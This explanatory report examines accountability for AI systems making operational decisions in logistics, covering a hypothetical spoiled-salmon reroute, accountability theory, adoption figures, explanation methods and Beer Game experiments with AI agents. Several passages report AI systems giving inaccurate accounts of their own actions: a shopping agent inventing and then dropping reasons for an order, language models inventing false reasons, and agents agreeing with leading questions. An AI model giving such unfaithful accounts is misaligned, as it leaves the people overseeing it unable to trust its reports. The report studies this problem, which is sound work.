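# Accountability for Opaque AI Decisions in Company Operations, and the Internal Oversight Proposed for Them

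## AI in company operations and what accountability requires

Operational decisions are the small choices involved in running a company, such as which road a truck takes, how much stock a warehouse orders, which shops get a scarce product, and what to do about a failing server. Firms now let AI systems make some of these decisions without a person approving each one. When one goes wrong and a customer, an insurer or the firm's own board asks why the system acted as it did and who is responsible, the firm may be unable to answer.

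Accountability is the duty of a person or body to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences for it. AI systems make that duty harder to fulfil in two ways. Their decisions can be opaque, meaning that people who need the reasons cannot obtain or understand them. They can also create a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility. Lawyers, consultants and researchers have proposed that firms name one employee to answer for each system, limit what the system may do without approval, keep protected records of its decisions, and have an independent unit check all of this.

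### A refrigerated load

In a hypothetical case, a food distributor uses an AI agent to manage trucks already on the road. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, rather than only giving advice. One of the trucks is carrying fresh salmon worth $400,000.

Just after two in the morning, a traffic feed reports a long closure ahead of the truck. The agent has the truck's position, the delivery deadline, the customer's penalty for lateness, fuel prices and tolls. It can reroute any load in the fleet, whatever the cargo is worth, and send the new route to the driver. It compares the alternatives and sends a southern route that it predicts will save $6,000, mostly by avoiding the penalty. The driver follows it. By the next afternoon the truck is in much hotter country than the original route crosses, the trailer's cooling unit cannot keep up, and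 the salmon spoils. The distributor's weather service had forecast the heat, but nobody at the firm can tell whether the agent never received the forecast or received it and gave it little weight.

If the southern road raised the chance of losing the $400,000 cargo by more than 1.5 percentage points, the expected loss exceeded the $6,000 saving, and the distributor would have done better to accept the delay. One spoiled load would cancel the predicted savings from about 67 such reroutes, so a system could appear to perform very well for months before anyone learned that its reroutes were losing money on average.

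Lawyers already warn clients about nearly the same accident. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a note for manufacturers from the US law firm Foley & Lardner, describes four hypothetical failures. In one, an agent reroutes a temperature-sensitive shipment to avoid a bottleneck and exposes it to extreme temperatures. In the other three, an agent over-orders because demand data is duplicated, cuts safety stock because supplier data is outdated, or pays for air freight because a lag in the data looks like a late delivery.

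### Optimisers, forecasts and agents

Behind the salmon's new route there would probably be three different kinds of system, and people in the industry call all of them AI.

An optimiser solves a stated mathematical problem. Here the problem might be to find, among the permitted routes, the one with the lowest value of

expected cost = fuel + tolls + (chance of arriving late × penalty for lateness).

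The program returns the cheapest route for its inputs, and an engineer can check that it did. But the formula has no term for heat, so the program can solve it correctly and still send the fish into the desert. If the distributor's engineers had added a term for the chance of spoilage multiplied by $400,000, the program would have rejected the southern road once its extra risk passed 1.5%.

A learned forecast, a model that makes estimates from past data, supplies the chance of arriving late. Walmart uses one to predict demand, and the prediction helps it plan stock levels across its network, according to Supply Chain Dive. A forecast does not move goods by itself. Its errors are hard to spot in a single case, because a 5% chance of delay is consistent with the truck arriving either late or on time.

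The agent is the part that chooses steps and carries them out. In the invented case, it reads the traffic feed, calls the forecast, runs the optimiser and changes the route. In May, the freight broker C.H. Robinson (2026) presented slides showing a real example, in which an agent handles a shipment that lacks a pickup confirmation. The agent asks the carrier whether the shipment left yesterday, learns that the product was not ready, and works out what to do next.

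Product names are a poor guide to which kind of system a firm has bought. The freight forwarder Flexport sells a tool that packs several suppliers' shipments into one container. Flexport calls it both an "AI agent" and an "AI optimization engine" on its product page, *AI agents that automate customs, cut costs, and remove friction*, and a "machine learning-powered algorithm" in its launch announcement (Flexport, 2026).

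How much a system may do without a person does not depend on what kind of system it is. A firm can let a simple optimiser act alone by connecting its output to the ordering system, or limit a sophisticated agent to giving advice. Some systems only advise. Walmart (2025) describes tools that let staff ask which items a store was short of and get recommended next steps, which staff then take or ignore. Other systems act after approval. Flexport's container tool keeps its recommendations in the platform until the customer accepts them. Others act alone. Walmart's Self-Healing Inventory detects an overstock and, according to the company, automatically redirects the goods to stores that need them.

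For the salmon, a system that only gave advice would have sent a message to a dispatcher's screen, and one that needed approval would have waited for a dispatcher to press a button at two in the morning. The distributor had chosen the third arrangement. People still shaped the result by writing the cost formula and granting permission to reroute any load, but they did so months earlier and without a particular truck in mind.

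### The parts of accountability

Writers on AI use "accountability" to mean very different things, from the traceability of a program's output to moral justifiability in general. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, the philosopher Lechterman (2021) finds that these uses share a common core. Someone accounts to someone else for some state of affairs according to some standard, and a sanction may follow if the account falls short. A firm has to settle each of these five elements.

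Accountability requires settling who must answer for a decision. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders argue, in Lechterman's summary, that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting the routing agent might prevent another loss, but it would not give the salmon's buyer an explanation or a refund. That is a good reason to reserve the duty to answer for people and organisations. The candidates are then the night supervisor, the head of logistics, the engineers who wrote the formula, a chief AI officer (an executive in charge of AI across the firm), the vendor that supplied the agent, and the distributor as a company.

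The next question is whom they answer to. Lechterman borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. In "agent accountability" (the agent is a person or body, not software), someone with delegated power reports to whoever delegated it, as the head of logistics reports to the chief executive. "Forensic accountability" means establishing who should answer for a harm, by standards that apply whether or not the parties have any such arrangement. An organisation can do well on one and badly on the other. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and highly unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. The distributor could likewise send its board a flawless weekly report on rerouting and still have nothing to offer the customer left without fish.

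The account could cover any of three decisions, each made by a different party. The most obvious is the instruction sent that night. The head of logistics could also reasonably be asked about the permission that covered every load regardless of value, and the engineers about the missing term for spoilage. A good explanation of one decision may not explain the other two.

It is harder to decide what standard to judge the reroute by. Measured by predicted savings, it was a success until the salmon got warm. The outcome was a disaster, but a sensible choice can also end badly. The fairest test is probably whether the extra risk, as someone could have estimated it at two in the morning, was below 1.5%. Lechterman argues that accountability can establish whether a standard was met, but not what the standard should be. If the distributor never decided how much risk to a cargo a given saving could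 justify, an investigator with a complete record of the night would still have no rule for judging the reroute.

Finally, a bad account must have consequences. The distributor might compensate the buyer, cut a manager's bonus, correct the formula or withdraw the agent's permission to move expensive loads. Without possible consequences, the people responsible for the agent have less reason to prepare a good account.

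Lechterman concludes that the parties must agree on the terms of accountability, and that those who owe an account must be able to give one. An accountability gap opens when either condition systematically fails. The distributor meets neither condition, because it never settled who answers for night-time reroutes and cannot reconstruct which factors the agent considered.

Transparency is a means to accountability and can exist without it. The distributor could publish its cost formula and every message the agent sent without anyone having a duty to answer questions about them. Legal liability and accountability can also exist separately. A court might order the distributor to pay for the salmon under its delivery contract without anyone learning why the truck went south, and a manager may have to explain a loss to the board even when no one has a legal claim.

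Moral blame is the most contested of these related concepts. Lechterman reports one view that people can be accountable only for what they are responsible for. Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote an early study of accountability and computers, disagrees. She holds that people can owe an account of what their subordinate, pet or machine has done, even when they are not responsible for it. Her view suits a company better, because a company can assign the duty to explain before anything goes wrong. The head of logistics was asleep and may deserve no blame for the reroute, but can still owe an explanation for it.

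### How far firms have delegated

The most concrete figures come from individual companies, and each company counts something different. C.H. Robinson (2026) announced in June that its technology was "autonomously handling 92% of 4PL shipments globally", from creating an order through routing and exceptions to paying the carrier. In fourth-party logistics, or 4PL, a provider runs a customer's whole shipping operation. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step* explains that the 92% applies to 4PL customers of one unit, Managed Solutions, which is separate from the company's traditional freight brokerage. C.H. Robinson handles 37 million shipments a year in all, and its announcement did not state how many of them are 4PL. "Autonomously" may not mean without human involvement, since the company's May slides include a human-in-the-loop step for managing exceptions. Automation has gone further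 in pricing, where an AI agent now answers every customer's request for a quote, in 31 seconds. Employees used to get to about 60% of them, chief executive Dave Bozeman told an audience, as reported in Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026).

At the parcel carrier UPS, the share of US-bound packages that cleared customs without human review rose from 21% in March 2025 to 90% by that September, according to PYMNTS's *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026). Few published figures are clearer than this one, which covers a single task, measured in the same unit at two dates.

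Walmart's public statements describe its AI systems and the savings from them, but do not give the share of decisions AI makes. The company credited Self-Healing Inventory with more than $55 million in savings by July 2025. *How Walmart uses AI to limit weather disruptions in its supply chain* (Garland, 2026) reports that the company also uses technology to work out how to reroute or position stock before severe weather. Much of its other AI use is advice to staff, who consult agents about bottlenecks and the use of resources (CFO Dive, 2026). Walmart's John Furner told reporters and staff in June 2026 that with agentic operations "it's early, and there's a lot that we have to learn" (Retail Brew).

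Flexport uses both arrangements. Its container tool waits for approval, while its routing guide automatically applies a customer's rules to every future shipment. The guide assigns containers according to whether the customer prefers the first available ship, the cheapest one or a set split of freight, as FreightWaves' *Flexport’s latest tech rollout comes amid–and alongside–global freight chaos* describes. In November 2026, Flexport let all its clients connect their own AI agents, which can book freight at a negotiated rate without anyone opening the platform, according to Newsroom America's *Flexport Opens Its Freight Platform to AI Agents With MCP* (2026). The agent that commits the money may therefore belong to Flexport's customer and run on a third company's model.

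Foley & Lardner writes, without citing a source, that AI agents manage about 40% of Flexport's freight forwarding. CallSphere's *Agentic AI in Supply Chain*, a marketing post by a seller of AI voice agents, attributes the same figure to a Flexport announcement in March 2026, but its list of sources is empty. Flexport gave no such share when it launched its agents that February. In March its chief executive, Ryan Petersen, stressed that the company had "our own people solving problems on the ground" in more than 40 locations, The Loadstar reported. The 40% figure should not count as evidence until someone produces the March announcement.

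The figure people quote most readily for business as a whole comes from IBM (2026), which worked with Oxford Economics to survey 2,000 chief executives and equivalent senior leaders in 33 geographies between February and April 2026. Respondents estimated that AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention today and expected it to make 48% by 2030. IBM's press release limits both figures to decisions "where consistency and guardrails can be codified". But the full study, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), applies them to operational decisions in general and adds that the automated ones are often codifiable, such as price updates, inventory allocation and shipment rerouting. Half of the codifiable decisions would be far fewer than half of all decisions. Even the 25% is an estimate by executives, not a count from company systems.

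Deloitte's *The Agentic Supply Chain* repeats a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI will make 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (2026) includes a projection that 45% of the world's 2,000 largest companies will adopt agents to coordinate their supply chains by 2029. This measures how many firms will use agents rather than how much they will let them decide. IBM reports that 61% of executives are "planning or executing" AI-led autonomy in inventory optimisation, a figure that combines plans with current practice.

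Most of these numbers come from businesses with something to sell. IBM and Deloitte advise companies on adopting AI, and C.H. Robinson and Flexport use it to attract shippers. S&P Global (2025) reported less change among people doing the work. In October 2025, most logistics professionals sensed that they were already using agents or dealing with them unseen, but they were not yet working differently. IBM's study also gives a reason to discount its respondents' forecasts. In 2024, nearly half of chief executives expected that by 2026 advanced AI would mainly be driving growth at their companies, but in 2026 only 10% reported that it was. The miss is large, although the comparison is rough because IBM changed its definition of advanced AI from generative to agentic in between.

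## Why the reasons for an operational decision can be hard to recover

After the salmon spoiled, nobody at the distributor could tell whether the routing agent had received the heat forecast. Several obstacles can cause that kind of ignorance, and removing one may leave the others in place. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traces opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and the scale and form of machine learning.

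The reasons for a decision can be hard to recover because a company chooses to keep them secret. The vendor that supplied the agent may refuse to show the distributor the agent's instructions, and a freight marketplace may hide the formula that ranks its carriers so that carriers cannot game it. The vendor and the marketplace still have this information, so a contract term or a court order could require them to disclose it.

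People can lack the skill to understand a decision even when they have access to every file. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Microsoft, where an optimiser decides which supplier's servers go to which data centre and when. The planners overseeing these shipments know the business, but they often lack the background to see why the optimiser made a particular choice. Answering a single what-if question used to take more than three operators and an on-call engineer.

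The size and form of a model can prevent experts, too, from recovering the reasons for a decision. A model trained to forecast delays may combine thousands of inputs using millions of numbers, all adjusted together during training. No single number represents "rain slows trucks in this valley", and the effect of rain may depend on the hour, the season and the road. An engineer can read every number and still be unable to tell the head of logistics why the model forecast a delay. Burrell describes this as a mismatch between calculation in so many dimensions and the kind of reasoning people can follow.

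The distributor could face all of these problems at once, and it could also lack the necessary records. If nobody stored the messages the agent received that night, no disclosure, training or method of explanation will reveal whether the forecast was among them.

### An allocation anyone can check

An optimiser should be the easiest system to explain, because an engineer can often write the whole problem on one page. Suppose the distributor has 100 units of a scarce product, and regions A and B each want 80. It expects to earn a margin of $10 on each unit it sends to A and $9 on each unit it sends to B. If a and b are the units each region gets, the program must

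maximise 10a + 9b, subject to a + b ≤ 100, 0 ≤ a ≤ 80 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 80.

The objective is the quantity to maximise. The constraints are the conditions a solution must meet. Here, the firm cannot send more units than it has, or more to a region than that region wants. The best solution sends 80 units to A and the remaining 20 to B, for $800 + $180 = $980.

Then a new forecast raises B's estimated margin to $10.50, and the split reverses, with 80 units going to B and 20 to A, for an expected $1,040. If B's true margin was $9 all along, the firm actually earns $200 + $720 = $920. It has lost $60 by moving 60 units from a region where each earned $10 to one where each earned $9.

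Optimisation software can also report a shadow price for each constraint, which is the amount by which the best result would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. Under the original estimates, a 101st unit of stock would go to B and earn $9, so the shadow price of stock is $9. If demand in A were 81 units, the program would move one unit from B to A and gain $1. Extra demand in B would be worth nothing, because B's existing demand is not fully met.

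| | B's margin estimated at $9 | B's margin estimated at $10.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Units to A | 80 | 20 |
| Units to B | 20 | 80 |
| Profit the firm expects | $980 | $1,040 |
| Profit if B's true margin is $9 | $980 | $920 |
| Shadow price of stock | $9 | $10 |
| Shadow price of A's demand limit | $1 | $0 |
| Shadow price of B's demand limit | $0 | $0.50 |

Shadow prices help show which limits matter, but any errors in the estimates carry over into them. According to the last row, the firm would gain 50 cents for each extra unit of demand for B when B is at $10.50. In fact, the firm would lose another dollar on each unit it moved from A to B.

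Even with all this information, the manager of region A has reason to be baffled. A has lost three-quarters of its supply, although its demand, its margin and the total stock have not changed. The cause lies entirely in another region's data. The size of the change is puzzling too, because the allocation depends only on which margin is higher. A two-cent rise in B's margin, from $9.99 to $10.01, cuts A's supply from 80 units to 20.

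A's manager may also think the split is unfair, and the formula cannot settle the question because it includes no measure of fairness. The distributor could have guaranteed each region at least 40 units. With the original estimates, that guarantee would have reduced profit by $20. With the mistaken estimate, it would have kept A at 40 units and raised the firm's profit from $920 to $940. It is up to managers to decide whether such a guarantee is worth having, and even a perfect explanation of the program's arithmetic would not show whether they had considered it.

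### Solving the problem again

The most direct way to answer A's manager is to change a constraint and run the program again. Suppose the manager asks why A could not have 50 units. An engineer adds the constraint a ≥ 50, and the program now splits the stock evenly, for an expected $1,025. Giving A 50 units would therefore cost $15, by the estimates the firm was using.

That answer is exact, but it would have made the mistake look justified. At B's true margin of $9, an even split earns $950, which is $30 more than the firm made. Re-solving shows what an alternative would have cost according to the model, but not whether the model's numbers were right or whether the firm should have chosen that objective.

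*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the reasons behind the cost. It turns a "why not?" question into a constraint and adds the requirement that the result be at least as good as the original optimum. If no solution satisfies all the constraints, software looks for a minimal conflicting set, in which removing any one constraint would resolve the conflict. For A's manager, the set is: A gets at least 50 units, the firm has only 100, and profit must reach $1,040. B's demand limit is not in the set, so the manager need not argue about it.

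Real conflicts involve more rules. In the team's main example, a student asks why a degree planner did not put a programming course in the fourth semester. The answer depends on eight of the degree's rules, including which courses must come before others and which run only in autumn or spring. A language model then writes the explanation. When gpt-4o received the conflicting rules as a plain list, its explanations covered 64% of the relevant reasons on average. When the prompt also showed how the rules were connected, coverage rose to 84%, which still left out about one reason in six. In a second test, on scheduling projects, coverage rose from 69% to 85%.

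A language model without this help can invent reasons, which is worse than omitting them. The researchers gave one only the plan and the data and asked why the course was not in the third semester. It answered that the change would break the order of prerequisites, but the third semester would have been just as good. The same mistake could occur with the allocation. If both margins were exactly $10, every split that used all the stock and respected the two demand limits would earn $1,000, and the program would return whichever one its procedure happened to reach. A manager who asked why A got 20 units and not 50 should be told that the objective did not favour 20, and any business reason given for the choice would be false.

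Microsoft's OptiGuide, which Li and colleagues built, lets planners run such tests in ordinary language. A planner types a question, and a language model translates it into a few lines of code. A safeguard checks the code, the optimiser solves the changed problem, and the language model writes up the result. In the researchers' demonstration, a coffee company asks what would happen if it banned shipments from one supplier to one roastery. The language model writes a constraint that sets those shipments to zero, and the optimiser, rather than the language model, calculates the new cost.

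The translation is the weak point. On five test problems, OptiGuide with GPT-4 reached 93% accuracy when its prompt included worked examples of the same type of question, and 84% at best on unfamiliar types. The scoring was strict, since one wrong answer failed a whole set of related questions. More worrying for an investigator, some of the code ran without errors but was completely wrong, for instance because it had matched the wrong name. Ambiguous questions are also a problem, since a planner who asks to bring a delivery forward by fifteen days might be counting from today, the planned date or the deadline.

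Two years later, Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions*, reported that the system in use at Microsoft, still with GPT-4, was about 90% accurate on the most common what-if questions. They estimate that it cuts the time planners spend investigating shipments by around 23%. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft and are assessing their own employer's tool, but the benefit is plausible because the old procedure was slow. Current models probably translate questions into code better than GPT-4 did. A planner who cannot read code still has no easy way to spot the remaining errors, because a correct answer to a slightly different question looks just like a correct answer to the one they asked. It would help to show the planner the new constraint in plain words, such as "A gets at least 50 units", before the optimiser runs.

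### Where the estimate came from

None of these tools explains the $10.50. If a learned forecast produced it, the usual remedy is feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs. SHAP, a popular method, assigns each input its average effect on the prediction when added to different combinations of the other inputs. Suppose the average forecast margin is $9.20. SHAP might attribute $1.50 to a recent promotion in B and minus $0.20 to fuel prices, which brings the total to $10.50.

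The distributor now knows where to look, but not whether the promotion raised B's margin, because the scores only describe how the model used its data. Attribution also cannot score something the model never received. If the routing forecast had no temperature input, heat would be missing from the list, and an investigator would notice the omission only if they thought of heat themselves.

The scores can also be unstable. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) checked two models that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs. They changed the data slightly and measured whether the most influential words stayed in the same order. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean no change, was 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

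A counterfactual explanation tries to answer the more practical question of what would have had to differ for the result to change. For A's manager, one answer is that B's estimated margin would have had to be below $10. Tracing that estimate back through the forecast might show that it would have been $9.00 without the promotion, and that A would then have received its 80 units. Anyone with access to the forecast and the optimiser can check this by rerunning them, so it is stronger evidence than an unsupported story about the promotion.

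But there are usually many correct counterfactuals. A would also have received 80 units if its own estimate had been above $10.50, or if the firm had held 160 units, enough for everybody. Which one to give depends on what the person asking can change. A regional manager may want to know how to earn more stock next month, while an auditor may care only about whether the promotion data was wrong. A counterfactual about the model can also be useless as advice about the world. Removing the promotion from the data would have changed the estimate, but cancelling the promotion itself might have driven away B's customers.

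One rerun proves less with an AI agent, because the agent may act differently on the same inputs. An investigator would have to rerun the night many times with the heat forecast and many times without it, then compare how often the truck went south.

### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

An agent can answer questions in plain English but may still be unable to explain its own decisions. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an exchange that an investor named Matt Smith posted as a screenshot in November 2026. Smith's shopping agent had bought four cartons of 18 eggs and could find no note explaining the number. It suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, the agent said it must have added the eggs "without any reason".

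One screenshot does not show how often this happens, but it illustrates the difficulty. The only thing the agent found in a record was that no note existed. Its theory about the photo was a plausible guess, which it dropped as soon as Smith objected. The explanation "without any reason" had no more evidence behind it than the misread list. Something in the agent's inputs or processing led to four cartons, but nothing in the conversation identified what it was.

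Researchers on explainable AI distinguish a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, from a faithful one, which reflects what actually produced the decision. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models' explanations of themselves are often plausible but questionably faithful. The model produces the explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it made the decision. It also tends to agree with the person asking. If a distributor asked the routing agent, "Did you ignore the heat?", the agent might apologize for ignoring a forecast it never received.

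*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions an added factor when, and only when, that factor changed the decision. In the salmon case, the distributor could add the heat forecast to the agent's inputs and see whether the route changed. A faithful explanation would name heat as a reason if the route changed, but not if the truck still went south. To run this test, the distributor would need to have kept the inputs and have access to the same version of the model.

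A model's explanations can still help predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short cases, such as a description of a patient who might have heart disease, and collected yes-or-no answers with explanations. Other models then tried to predict how each model would answer a slightly different case. Seeing the explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors, depending on which model they were predicting. A model's own explanation helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models' explanations contain some information about their own behaviour that outsiders lack, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument.

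However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An average improvement in prediction helps someone choose which model to buy, but an investigator with one spoiled load and one explanation needs to know whether that explanation is misleading, and cannot tell from its wording. The study also covered single judgments, while a routing agent may take dozens of steps before it changes a route.

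Many agents write out intermediate reasoning before they act, so it is not an after-the-fact explanation. Researchers who monitor advanced models are finding that this reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to how the models reach their decisions, as models solve more hard problems without writing out the steps.

A record of what the agent did is more reliable. Chaduvula and colleagues examined 50 runs of an agent handling airline customers' requests. A second language model read the record of each run, including the agent's actions and their results, and marked six kinds of fault. The agent had lost track of the situation, for example by relying on outdated details, in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. When the researchers applied SHAP to the marks, they could rank the faults by importance across all the runs, but they still needed the record to see what had gone wrong in a particular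 run.

The exact percentages deserve little weight, because there were only 50 runs, a language model marked them, and the published rates fit 31 successful runs although the paper's results list 28. The underlying point does not depend on those percentages. A record of the salmon delivery would show whether the weather service's forecast reached the agent before it changed the route, so the distributor would know whether to repair a data feed or restrict the agent. If the forecast did arrive, the record would not show why the agent gave it so little weight.

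### What practitioners ask for

People who govern AI inside companies appear to have reached a similar view. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts at large firms expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance decisions. They found that interest had shifted from methods like feature attribution towards the ability to trace and control what agents do.

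The interviewees' worries explain the change, because explaining one model's prediction would not address them. Some firms have thousands of agents, many built by employees without technical training, and nobody has a full list. An agent often has all the access of its creator. One interviewee in healthcare described how an employee authorized to see patient records could build an agent and share it with an unauthorized colleague, who could then see the records through it. Agents also call other agents, including ones outside the firm, so the cause of a bad action may be several agents removed from the one that carried it out.

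Interviewees wanted to know, before anything went wrong, which agents existed, who owned them, what each could do and which other systems it relied on. For agents already at work, they wanted a way to stop the agent and a trace of each decision, including the permissions and data the agent had at the time. In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic safeguards that block forbidden actions as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. Elsayed and Jones report that 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical. That figure excludes those who answered "critical", so it does not show that executives care less about oversight.

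Both researchers work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Their proposed "agent card", a standard description of each agent, would suit such a product. They do not explain how they chose the interviewees or the executives. The survey is therefore weak evidence about companies in general, though the interviews are useful for the specific problems they describe.

Some practitioners also expect too much from traces. Elsayed and Jones use the term for records that include both the agent's tool use and its written reasoning, and an interviewee valued them because "they show the reasoning steps the agent took to reach a decision". If the logging works and the record shows a request to the weather service at 2:04, the agent made that request. But the written reasoning is the agent's own account, so it needs to be checked like any other account.

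### The charge of a double standard

Human managers are opaque too. A night dispatcher who had sent the salmon south might not remember why, or might give a plausible reason the next morning that had played no part in the decision. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed something similar in 1977, when they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. In a 2019 article on transparency, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people often demand more of algorithms than of human decision-makers, from whom they accept ordinary reasons without asking how the brain produced them.

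No firm has a complete account of how its dispatchers think, which is a good reason not to require one of a model's inner workings before it may move freight. But companies do not usually rely on a dispatcher's explanation alone. They know what training the dispatcher had, colleagues can say whether the explanation fits, and a dispatcher who falsely denies seeing a forecast may lose the job. A firm can also assume that almost any dispatcher knows fish spoils in the heat, but it has less reason to assume that an AI agent will act on this every time, even if the agent can explain it perfectly when asked.

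The number of decisions also matters. A dispatcher with a bad habit affects the loads on one shift, but an agent with the same habit can affect every truck in the fleet, all night, before anyone in the office notices a pattern. It is therefore reasonable to ask for better evidence about the agent than about the dispatcher.

Some of that evidence is much easier to get from a machine than from a person. With the agent's inputs and the same version of the model, the distributor could remove the weather forecast and rerun the decision a hundred times within hours. Nobody could repeat the dispatcher's original decision without the forecast even once. The optimiser's engineers can also give A's manager a formula to rework with different numbers, which a sales director who had divided the 100 units by instinct could not do.

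## What experiments with AI-run supply chains found

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI agents' choices vary on the same inputs by having the agents run the same simulated supply chain repeatedly. Most of the simulations are versions of the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s.

### The Beer Game

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, which form a supply chain. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain or, at the factory, how many to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players cannot talk to each other. In a typical version, an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but cannot ship costs $1.

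Customers buy 4 cases of beer a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. This one increase can disrupt orders along the whole chain. Suppose each firm wants two weeks of sales in stock or on order, and expects future sales to match the latest week's. When sales rise from 4 to 8, the retailer orders 8 cases to replace what it sold and another 8 to raise its stock from 8 to 16. The wholesaler receives this order for 16 and, by the same rule, orders 40. The distributor then orders 112, and the factory brews 328. A week later the retailer orders only 8 cases, and the wholesaler, which now has too much beer, orders nothing.

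Small changes in demand can grow into large swings further up the supply chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Researchers measure it with the bullwhip ratio, the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. In a 1989 experiment, John Sterman found that people make the swings worse because they do not fully count the stock already on its way, and so order it again. The effect remained when Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later removed the usual business causes, such as price changes and bulk ordering, and told participants how demand was distributed.

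### Thirty runs of the same game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had a separate AI agent run each of the four firms. Every week, a program sent each agent data on its stock, unfilled orders, latest customer order and a few similar facts, and the agent replied with a number. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times with the same customer demand and instructions. They compared the results with those of 12 games played by more than 100 Georgia Tech students.

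The best AI set-up averaged $652 in costs over 20 weeks, 80% less than the student average of $3,207. It used a very small Qwen model, listed as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but Qwen2.5 3B in its cost table. A coordinating program sent all four agents data on what customers were buying that week, and each agent had a spending cap.

A few very expensive student games account for much of the 80% gap. The median student game cost $1,735, which the AI set-up beat by 62%, and the best cost $695.50, which it beat by only 6%. The researchers had already excluded one game that cost $208,920. Using students probably matters less, because earlier studies found that experienced managers get similar results in the Beer Game.

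The choice of model made the largest difference. Supply chains run by GPT-5 mini without any help cost 33% less than the student average, while those run by the older GPT-4o mini cost more than twice as much as the students'. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. Newer models have superseded all of these, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the costs a firm would see today.

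The variation between runs is harder to dismiss because it persisted as models improved. Long and colleagues measure it with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the cost divided by its mean. Across identical 20-week games, it ranged from 13% to 46% depending on the model. The paper describes this as the range for earlier models, but the 46% comes from Llama 4 Maverick, a newer model that cut costs by 82% compared with its predecessor. GPT-4o mini had the lowest variation, at 13%, but it performed consistently badly.

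Student results varied even more, from $695.50 to $8,784.50, but different people played those games, while every AI run used the same model and instructions. So the comparison does not show that a given manager would be less consistent than a given model.

Small changes in the instructions also affected costs. When the researchers replaced the goal of minimising "total costs" with one that named the two costs, for stock and for unfilled orders, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. The paper describes the effect on advanced models as negligible, but its table shows Qwen's average cost rising from $728 to $1,236. An engineer would probably consider such an edit a clarification, and anyone investigating a bad order months later would be unlikely to ask about it.

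### Where the variation comes from

Long and colleagues call the growth of this inconsistency within the chain "agent bullwhip". They calculate how much the order that one firm places in one week varies across the 30 runs, measured as a variance. Agent bullwhip occurs when that variance increases from one firm to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next at the same firm. Unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, which describes swings within a single game, it describes differences between games that had the same customers and the same instructions.

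In real operations demand varies as well, so the researchers split the variance of an order in two:

variance of orders = variance caused by demand + variance caused by the agents' decisions.

The variance in orders that remains, on average, when demand is fixed comes from the agents' decisions, and its growth up the supply chain is called "decision bullwhip". To isolate it, the researchers had customers buy exactly 4 cases every week. The agents' orders still differed from run to run, modestly at the retailer and much more towards the factory and later in the game.

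A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose each firm's order contains a random error with variance s². Each firm keeps enough stock for θ weeks of expected demand, and when a new order comes in, it moves its forecast a fraction λ of the way towards it. Then the variance caused by decisions at the k-th firm in the chain is at least

2s² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

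With three weeks of stock and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The retailer's orders have a variance of 2s², and the lower limits for the wholesaler, distributor and factory are 7.2s², 20.7s² and 55.9s². The factory's variance is therefore at least 28 times the retailer's, even though every agent is equally erratic and customer demand is constant. The model allows negative orders, which real firms cannot place, so it is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting amounts.

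A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask the model many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers per order and then with 100, but the orders still varied widely between runs. This is partly because, according to the formula, halving the error at every firm would still leave the factory with 28 times the retailer's variance.

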